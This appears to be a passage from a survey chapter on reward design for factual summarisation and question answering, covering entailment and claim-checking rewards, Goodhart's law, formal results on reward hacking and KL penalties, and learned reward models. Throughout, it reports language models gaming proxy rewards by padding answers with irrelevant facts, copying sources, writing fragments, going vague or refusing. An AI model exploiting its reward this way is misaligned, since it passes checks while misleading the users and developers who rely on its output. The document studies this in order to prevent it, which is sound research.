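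Two radiologists then compared summaries of 50 Stanford reports. They judged the model trained on both rewards more correct than the next-word model in 31 per cent of comparisons and less correct in 14 per cent. They also preferred it overall, by 48 per cent to 28, but found it less fluent in 33 per cent of comparisons and more fluent in 7 per cent. The test left out the model trained on ROUGE alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists would notice what the fact reward added.

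Because most conditions are absent from most reports, a bad summary can still earn a high reward. For a patient with clear lungs, the next-word model wrote that there might be pneumonia, and this summary scored 0.75. The program records only whether a condition is present, so the reward doesn't penalize a summary for putting it on the wrong side of the body. The method also needs a short, fixed list of facts that matter, which news articles don't have.

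### Asking whether the source supports the summary

Roit and colleagues used a reward that needs neither a list of facts nor a reference. Like Pasunuru and Bansal's Entail reward, this reward relies on an entailment classifier, which here estimates the probability that the article supports the finished summary. The training reward is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{supported} \mid x, y) \;-\; \alpha\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

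where the second term is the usual KL penalty. A probability of 0.9 has a logarithm of −0.1 and a probability of 0.01 has one of −4.6, so a summary that the classifier firmly rejects loses a great deal.

Using the reference as the standard, as Entail did, would be unwise on XSum, the dataset in this study. Each XSum reference is the article's opening sentence, which often contains details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. When people checked 100 of these references against their articles, they judged the reference consistent with the article only 23.6 per cent of the time.

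All models in the table have 11 billion parameters. The filtered model was trained to predict the next word using only references that the classifier accepted. For the last two columns, three people judged each of 100 summaries and answered no if they saw even a slight fault.

| Training | Accepted by classifier (%) | ROUGE-1 | Average length | Judged supported (%) | Judged to cover the main points (%) |
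|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 63.9 | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Next-word, filtered | 74.5 | 43.8 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 61.3 |
| Entailment reward, strong KL penalty | 83.2 | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0 | 70.6 |
| Entailment reward, weak KL penalty | 94.7 | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 |

Support roughly doubled in human evaluations, which is strong evidence that the reward worked. The judges also thought the summaries covered the main points better, even though ROUGE scores fell.

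Still, the classifier accepted nearly all of the final model's summaries, but people accepted little more than half. Of the 39 summaries that a majority of judges rejected, 28 added small details such as a name, number, place or job title. The classifier accepted most of these, and training can't remove errors that the reward doesn't detect.

The summaries also became vaguer. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training, nearly always from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one. For example, one summary first said that two astronauts had "landed in Florida" and later that they had "returned to Earth". Another first said that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" and later only that they had been arrested. The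 smallest model, with 220 million parameters, went much further in this direction and cut its summaries to about half the length of the references.

### How much of the gain is copying?

A sentence copied from the source is almost certain to be consistent with it. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed comparing each system with a control that copies equally often. They divided the training data into four parts, according to how many of a summary's words appear in its article, and trained one ordinary model on each. People judged the summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, the most abstractive of the four models took 50 per cent of its words from the source, and the judges called its summaries faithful 72 per cent of the time. The model that copied most took 87 per cent of its words from the source, and the judges called its summaries faithful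 89 per cent of the time.

The next table applies this test to two earlier methods for improving faithfulness. Loss truncation ignores the training examples that the model predicts least well, and DAE training ignores the words that a checker marks as unsupported. Neither method uses reinforcement learning, but the test would work the same way for a model trained with it. The last column is a straight-line estimate between the two nearest control models.

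| System | Words found in source (%) | Judged faithful (%) | Control with equal copying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all the data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| DAE training | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Both methods improved on ordinary training, but neither beat a model trained on more extractive summaries. Ladhak and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from copying. Their figures only partly support this, because the extra copying under loss truncation corresponds to a gain of only 0.6 points on the control curve, whereas the method gained 3.8. Ordinary training was well below the curve, so some of the gain may have come from making up that shortfall.

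The selector does beat its control. It generates one summary with each of the four control models and uses a trained checker to pick the most abstractive one that seems faithful. This shows that a system can be more faithful without copying more.

Roit and colleagues did not include such a control. The share of summary words found in the article rose from 69 to 75 per cent under their entailment reward, so copying may explain part of the gain. But the copied passages averaged only about one word, so the model wasn't copying whole phrases.

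### Checking an answer claim by claim

Long answers to open questions usually have no single source, so researchers have used rewards that check claims against web pages. A language model splits the answer into short claims, a search engine finds evidence for each, and a model checks whether the evidence supports the claim.

The obvious reward, the share of claims that pass, favours short answers. An answer with 5 claims, all correct, scores 1.00, while an answer with 18 correct claims out of 20 scores 0.90, although it contains far more information. A designer might therefore add a term that rewards detail, such as 0.1 times the logarithm of one plus the number of correct claims.

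| Answer | Share correct | Share correct plus detail term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, 5 right | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 20 claims, 18 right | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| The same 20 claims plus 20 true but irrelevant ones | 0.95 | 1.32 |

With the detail term, the second answer scores slightly higher than the first, but the padded answer now scores higher than both. Padding also raises the share of correct claims, because adding easy facts makes the errors a smaller fraction of the total.

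Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this happen at Meta. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their solution was to add a term for relevance. If an answer makes $T$ claims and $F$ of them pass, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, w,$$

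where $w$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on six sets of questions. In the table, the win rate shows how often another language model, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Correct claims (%) | Correct claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
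|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The model with the best accuracy had the lowest win rate. Adding the relevance term reduced accuracy only slightly and brought the win rate back above 50 per cent, but a heavier weight on detail lowered the win rate again. Supervised training beforehand had already raised accuracy to 55.9 per cent, so the reward produced only part of the gain. The study had no human evaluation.

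### All-or-nothing rewards and checklists

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. A model can't raise this reward by padding its answers, but it can by shortening them. If each claim has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims is free of errors 59 per cent of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12 per cent of the time.

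The KL penalty had to counter this, and when the penalty was weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, the average number of claims in biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it stopped making were wrong. Its score on a general test of helpfulness barely changed, from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas training on the share of correct claims lowered it to 42.2. Language models made all of these judgments.

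Other designers specify what an answer should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had language models write a rubric for each question, listing the points a good answer must cover and some optional ones. They compared a reward for answers with no unsupported sentences, a reward for covering the rubric, and a mixture of the two with a small relevance term.

| Reward (4-billion-parameter model) | Answers with no unsupported sentence (%) | Rubric coverage |
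|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 0.459 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 0.334 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 | 0.546 |
| Mixture | 27.3 | 0.499 |

Each reward alone improved one quality and damaged the other. The mixture improved both, but it improved support less than half as much as the single reward did. Language models also judged these results, so it is uncertain whether readers would find the answers more useful.

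Designers disagree on whether short or long answers are the bigger problem. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual score with a penalty for answers that give little information. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead penalises answers that are too long or repetitive, and adds a reward model of human preferences.

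### Rewarding only what the model writes itself

Copying becomes a problem again when a system answers questions from passages supplied with them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a common reward for this task, the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. If the passages support a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of those the model words itself, and $\rho$ is the share of sentences copied, the reward is

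$$s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

Suppose the passages support 95 per cent of the sentences a model copies and 80 per cent of those it writes itself. If the model copies 70 per cent of its sentences instead of 40 per cent, the reward rises from 0.86 to about 0.91, but the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

The table shows how a 9-billion-parameter model responded to training on this reward.

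| Training | Sentences supported (%) | Text copied (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 |

With the plain reward, the model scored close to the maximum, but it mostly copied and wrote very little. Adding the KL penalty stopped the extra copying but made the model refuse more often. With the copying penalty, the model declined most questions.

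Pham and colleagues instead reward individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, less than half of it is copied in runs of five or more words, and it adds something the question doesn't already imply. GRPO then compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38 per cent, and the median number of supported sentences among them rose by 46 per cent.

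Human judges confirmed the direction of this result. On 250 questions, they found 24.8 per cent of the trained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2 per cent before training. They also compared 75 pairs of whole answers, preferring the trained model's 22 times and the original's 12 times, but 75 pairs are too few to be conclusive. However, the trained model refuses less often when the passages don't contain the answer, which is a drawback.

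### Do the gains survive independent tests?

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested five training methods, including Meta's, and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and gave all the versions the same tests. Apart from one version that mostly gave answers of a few words, the only significant improvement was a gain of 0.017 on biographies for Meta's method. The scale ran from 0 to 1 and combined accuracy and detail, leaving out irrelevant claims.

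This is weaker evidence against Meta's method than it seems, because the reproduction of its original experiment used only a tenth as much training as published, and the common test also had a reduced budget. The study does confirm that padding earns reward. About 36 per cent of the biographies from Meta's method contained true claims that didn't address the prompt, and the reward rose with the number of such claims.

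Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was right on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. A model rewarded by such a checker would lose reward for many true statements, probably most often obscure ones that a web search can't confirm. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the measured accuracy of the longer answers by about 20 points, a bigger change than any training method produced.

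Using a different language model for the final evaluation doesn't fully solve this problem. Gehrmann had several models judge whether articles supported their summaries, and their judgments matched people's 70 to 74 per cent of the time. Two of the strongest models agreed with each other in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for human judges. If a checker and an evaluator make the same mistakes, a policy that learns to exploit the checker can also get a higher factuality score from the evaluator.

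## Why can a higher proxy score mean worse text?

Training on ROUGE-L led a model to write sentence fragments, and rewarding correct claims led to biographies filled with irrelevant facts. Researchers usually explain such results with Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The better-known later wording is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

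The law describes a pattern and leaves its cause open. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing high scores also chooses large errors. A summary can have the highest ROUGE score partly because it happens to use the journalist's words.
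- In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when ROUGE training led a model to write fragments that ordinary summarisers don't produce.
- In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the proxy without affecting the goal. Informative answers tend to contain many correct claims, but adding true statements about immigration law doesn't make a biography more informative.
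- In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. For example, a company could publish web pages to mislead a program that checks claims by searching the web.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of these, and some would not call it a collapse, because higher scores still go with better results. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

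### Choosing by a noisy score

Let $U$ be a summary's proxy score and $V$ its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $c$, the expected quality of a summary with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = c\,u.$$

ROUGE had a correlation of about 0.3 with human judgements of individual summaries in the ratings that Böhm and colleagues analysed. With that correlation, a summary two standard deviations above average on ROUGE is expected to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in quality. Quality varies widely among summaries with that score, so about 26 per cent of them would be worse than average.

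Generating more candidates raises expected quality only slowly. The highest score among 10 random candidates averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest among 1,000 about 3.2. Choosing by ROUGE therefore gives an expected quality of 0.46 with 10 candidates and 0.97 with 1,000. A perfect judge of quality would reach 1.03 with only four candidates.

Still, under these assumptions a higher score never means lower expected quality, so random error alone can't explain why readability fell when Paulus and colleagues trained a model on ROUGE-L. The formula holds only for summaries like those used to measure the correlation, and training changes the summaries.

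The rated summaries included some from Paulus and colleagues' next-word and mixed models but none from the model trained on ROUGE-L alone, so the correlation of 0.3 doesn't show how well ROUGE measures the quality of fragments. The rated summaries also included the references, which have perfect ROUGE scores, so the assumption of a normal distribution is doubtful.

A much higher correlation would not solve this problem. Suppose a reward counts the facts in a summary, and the benefit to a reader of $f$ facts is $f - f^2/20$, because extra facts make the text harder to follow. Among summaries with two to five facts, the benefit rises from 1.8 to 3.75, and its correlation with the reward is above 0.99. But the benefit peaks at ten facts and falls to zero at twenty. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term model insufficiency for cases like this, where a simple rule fits the observed cases but optimisation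 then moves to cases where the terms the rule leaves out matter.

### Qualities that the reward leaves out

A reward can also do harm by omitting some qualities, even if it measures the others perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved this for a model in which a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world. The person's utility $U(s_1, \dots, s_L)$ increases with each attribute. Limited resources impose the constraint $C(s_1, \dots, s_L) \le 0$, and $C$ also increases with each attribute, so at the limit, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes but omits at least one.

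Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that could raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy score would then increase, so optimisation could not have settled there.

Suppose a summary is limited to 60 words and uses $f$ words to state facts and $k$ words to explain and connect them. Suppose also that the benefit to a reader is $\sqrt{f} + \sqrt{k}$, so each extra word of either kind adds less than the one before. If the reward counts only the words used for facts, training increases $f$ and moves down this table.

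| Words on facts (the reward) | Words on explanation | Benefit to reader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 60 | 0 | 7.7 |

The reward rises throughout optimization, but the text improves for the reader only at first. It then declines until it is worse than it was at the start. Telegraphic summaries that cover every topic but are hard to read would fit this pattern.

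The second theorem is stronger, giving two conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever incomplete proxy the designer chooses. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when returns diminish. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

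The second condition is doubtful for summaries, because unreadable text is usually useless rather than infinitely bad. In the table, the benefit can't drop below 7.7. The more basic assumption that qualities compete is also doubtful. A poor summariser wastes words, so training can improve coverage and readability together until the waste is gone. Roit and colleagues rewarded summaries only for being supported by the article, and judges found that coverage of the main points also improved. The theorems also assume that optimisation continues until the proxy reaches its maximum, but real training often stops early or includes a KL penalty.

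*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a related proof by Wang and Huang that a system optimising a limited set of measurements must neglect the qualities those measurements don't cover.

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. Chen and Bansal did something similar when they used ROUGE to train the network that chose sentences but kept the network that rewrote them fixed. This is harder when one network does everything, because any change to its parameters can affect every quality of the text.

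The other remedy is to revise the reward during training. At each stage, the designer rewards the attributes with the highest ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost. At the top of the table, one more word of fact is worth about 0.16 to the reader and one more word of explanation about 0.07, so the designer should reward facts first. At 30 words each, one more word of either is equally valuable, and the designer should change the reward or stop training.

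This guarantees improvement only if the steps are small and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. If the optimiser may sacrifice a lot of one quality for a tiny gain in another, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. For text, the designer would also have to keep asking readers what they now lack.

### When can a proxy and the true objective disagree?

A designer would like to know in advance whether raising a proxy could ever lower the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this question precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

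$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if it and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable if no such pair exists. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to language models and shows that adding rewards that are sensible on their own can produce hacking.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a less valuable choice above a more valuable one, though it may rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen, which is equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The same arithmetic would apply to a summary with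 three equally important facts, where the reward could omit one fact without becoming hackable, but not two.

The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a text generator assigns probabilities, and this makes disagreement much harder to avoid. Suppose a model can write three summaries of an article, with these values:

| Summary | Proxy | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
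| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three summaries correctly, but the rewards are still hackable. A policy that writes A 55 per cent of the time and C 45 per cent has a higher expected proxy score than one that always writes B (0.55 versus 0.50), but lower expected quality (0.55 versus 0.60).

Expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities. For one article, a proxy therefore ranks every possible policy correctly only if it equals the true quality multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes every sufficiently small change to the probabilities of some policy. Two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies in such a set identically, unless one of the rewards is the same for all of them.

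*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives this result from a broader theory based on simple geometry. A pair of rewards is hackable if a small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Such a change exists unless the gradients of the two rewards point in the same direction.

Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if one considers only policies with nearly the highest possible score. It also holds for policies close to a starting model, although staying close keeps the possible loss small. For example, suppose a model writes A, B and C equally often. Taking 2 percentage points from B and giving 1.1 to A and 0.9 to C raises the expected proxy score by 0.001 and lowers the expected quality by 0.001.

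When the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that doesn't simply reproduce its ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds that the policies must not all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original theorem. They would lie on one line if each were a different mixture of summaries A and B. The theorem could apply to a company choosing among ten finished summarisers, but it only guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists. It doesn't show that ROUGE is one, and checking would require knowing the true quality of the ten systems.

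Real language models don't quite satisfy the open-set assumption, because a network with a few billion parameters can't represent every small change to the probabilities of $10^{40}$ texts. This limit probably does little to prevent a higher proxy score from meaning worse text, since the gradients of the proxy and the true objective would still have to point the same way across billions of parameters.

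A better reason for caution is that the definition is very strict. It counts a disagreement about two policies even if training would never reach them or their quality differs by a trivial amount. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and say that hackability far from guarantees hacking. They conclude that designers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other works that propose limiting optimisation.

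### What does staying near the starting model guarantee?

The KL penalty is the usual way to limit optimisation, and its effect depends on outputs that the starting model rarely produces. Suppose that half of a model's summaries are mediocre, 49 per cent are good, and 1 per cent consist of fragments that match many words of the reference. These three kinds of summary have proxy scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and true qualities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Across the starting model's summaries, the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.71, far higher than ROUGE's. The table shows the best policy for each penalty strength $\beta$, found by multiplying each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its proxy score, and rescaling.

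| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Fragments (%) | Average proxy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 73 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 99.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces mediocre summaries with good ones. As the penalty weakens, the fragments come to make up most of the output, because the exponential multiplier grows most for the highest scores. Quality rises and then collapses. Researchers have also measured this pattern with learned rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage where raising the proxy lowers the true reward.

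The danger is hard to detect beforehand. A designer who read 50 of the starting model's summaries would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no fragments. According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), earlier research also found the harm among high-reward outputs that the starting model seldom produces. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of errors in the proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious part, and constructs a case in which training lowers true quality even though the reward had looked predictive.

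Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask what a designer can guarantee when a proxy is correlated with the true reward, as in this example. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $c$ with the true reward on the starting model's outputs. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy lowers the true reward below the starting model's. This definition does not count every trivial disagreement between the two rewards as hacking, and it excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies.

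They measure distance with the chi-squared divergence, which for one input is

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} - 1\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model. Let $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ be the changes in average proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations of the starting model's outputs. Their theorem is

$$\Delta V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\Delta U - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

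If the proxy gain exceeds the square-root term, the true reward must have improved. For the policy with $\beta = 0.3$ in the table, the proxy gain is 0.55 standard deviations and the square-root term is 0.45. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain in quality of at least 0.028, and the actual gain is 0.032. For $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem allows quality to fall by up to 0.35, and it falls by 0.32.

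The guarantee is much weaker for a proxy like ROUGE. At a given chi-squared distance, no policy can raise the proxy by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. When $c$ is 0.3, the factor $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ is 0.95, so training would have to achieve more than 95 per cent of that maximum before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows $c$, which is doubtful for text. Published correlations are measured on summaries from several systems, but the theorem requires the correlation on the starting model's outputs. That correlation also pools all inputs, so a proxy could have a high correlation merely because some articles are easy to summarise, and still misrank summaries of the same article.

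Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence, because it grows much faster for unusual outputs. If training makes an output 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence of that output counts as 6.9 in the average that defines KL divergence and 999 in the one that defines chi-squared divergence.

They tested both penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. The starting model's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Training with the best penalty strength raised it to 16.81 under KL and 16.94 under chi-squared. Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the difference of 0.13 between them was small compared with the variation of 0.27 between KL runs.

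The researchers chose the best strength using the true reward, which a designer usually can't do. They also found that a policy could exploit the larger reward model, so even the "true" reward in this test was a proxy.

### When errors can be extreme

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimising a proxy also depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. According to the summary of their results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when very high quality is more common than very large errors, and it becomes useless and then harmful as large errors become more common. The proofs cover only particular families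 of distributions.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment on legal reasoning that resembles the weak form. Researchers trained a language model on a proxy based on surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Training pushed the features as far as the limit on answer length allowed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that extreme errors in the proxy can make a KL penalty fail completely. The paper models the proxy as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential function. If the proxy is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero.

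Suppose the chance that an output's reward exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the starting model. A policy can make outputs with rewards above 1,000 appear 1 per cent of the time. Those outputs have an average reward of 1,500, so the overall average rises by about 15. The KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.15. If the policy instead makes rewards above a million appear once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. Nearly every output is unchanged, so average quality hardly improves. If rewards followed a standard normal distribution, values above 1,000 would be so rare that making them appear 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

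This kind of failure can't happen with ROUGE, because its scores lie between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward rules it out. They also tested two learned reward models whose scores have no fixed limit, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. Their search was not exhaustive, since there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible token sequences of the length they tested.

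A proxy can be unsafe even if its error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. The last condition is unrealistic for text, since there is a limit to how good a summary of a short article can be. Independence is even more doubtful, and the researchers say it seems to fail in practice.

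They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only for mediocre outputs. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero for all others. With no error, an excellent output needs a quality of 6 to score 6, which happens about once in a billion times. A mediocre output needs only an error of about 6, or three standard deviations, which is roughly a million times more common. The highest scores therefore belong almost entirely to mediocre outputs. Average quality stays less than one standard deviation above the original average, however high the scores one selects for.

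Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why researchers have observed overoptimisation with learned rewards that appear to be light-tailed. They propose looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value. ROUGE is far from meeting that standard, because it ignores grammar and a policy can match more words by writing ungrammatically.

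## Does learning the reward from people solve the problem?

A reward model learns from human judgements, so it can account for grammar, relevance and anything else that influences the judges, without needing a formula for each. In two experiments on summarisation, people clearly preferred summaries from models trained with a learned reward to those from models trained with ROUGE or next-word prediction. But a reward model is trained on only a limited sample of judgements, some of which may be wrong, and it makes errors that a policy can exploit.

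### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Researchers usually collect comparisons, in which a judge reads a source $x$ and two summaries of it and picks the better one. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer now produces a single number, $r(x,y)$. It predicts that the judge will choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

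This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the judge chose $y^+$ and rejected $y^-$, training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the model gives two summaries scores of 1.2 and 0.2, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that the judge will choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chooses the first and 1.31 if the judge chooses the second, so a surprising choice changes the model more.

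The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score for an article doesn't change it. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the model to rank summaries of the same article, which ROUGE does poorly.

### A reward from 2,500 rated summaries

Böhm and colleagues trained a reward on the same 2,500 rated summaries they had used to test ROUGE. They turned the ratings into up to ten pairs per article. A BERT network converted the article and the summary into vectors, and a small trained network converted the vectors into a score, so the reward needs no reference summary.

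On summaries held out from training, the learned reward had a Spearman correlation of 0.505 with human ratings, well above ROUGE's. Of the summaries it classified as good, 56 per cent met the researchers' definition of good, compared with 44 per cent for the best automatic metric.

The researchers also tried a formula designed by hand. It takes the average similarity between the summary's sentences and the article's, and subtracts a penalty for similarity among the summary's own sentences. With the same BERT network, its correlation was only 0.325, and the best version with a different network reached 0.396. The formula may have failed because it rewards a summary for resembling all of the article's sentences, including the minor ones.

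The held-out summaries came from the same systems as the training summaries, so these correlations don't show how the reward would score unfamiliar text. A better test is to train a summariser with the learned reward. Böhm and colleagues did this by substituting it for the ROUGE-L reward in Chen and Bansal's system. Three people then rated the old and new summaries of 20 articles on a three-point scale. The average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20, while ROUGE-1 on the full test set fell from 40.9 to 39.2. The new summary got the higher rating for 75 per cent of the articles and the old one for 15 per cent.

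The difference was statistically significant despite the small sample, but the design gave the policy few chances to exploit the reward. Training changed only the network that chose sentences, and the system stopped adding sentences once a summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference. The learned reward also did best in the separate test of extractive summaries, but there the researchers had added a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that the system chose. Part of that success may therefore come from this hand-written rule.

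### A larger experiment with Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea at OpenAI with far more data. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and then used it to train a policy with PPO and a KL penalty. They repeated parts of this cycle, so later reward models also learned from the outputs of earlier policies. The general procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

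The judgements were a weakness of the earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, because the judges liked copied text and often disagreed with the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues trained their judges, answered their questions and monitored their work. These judges agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

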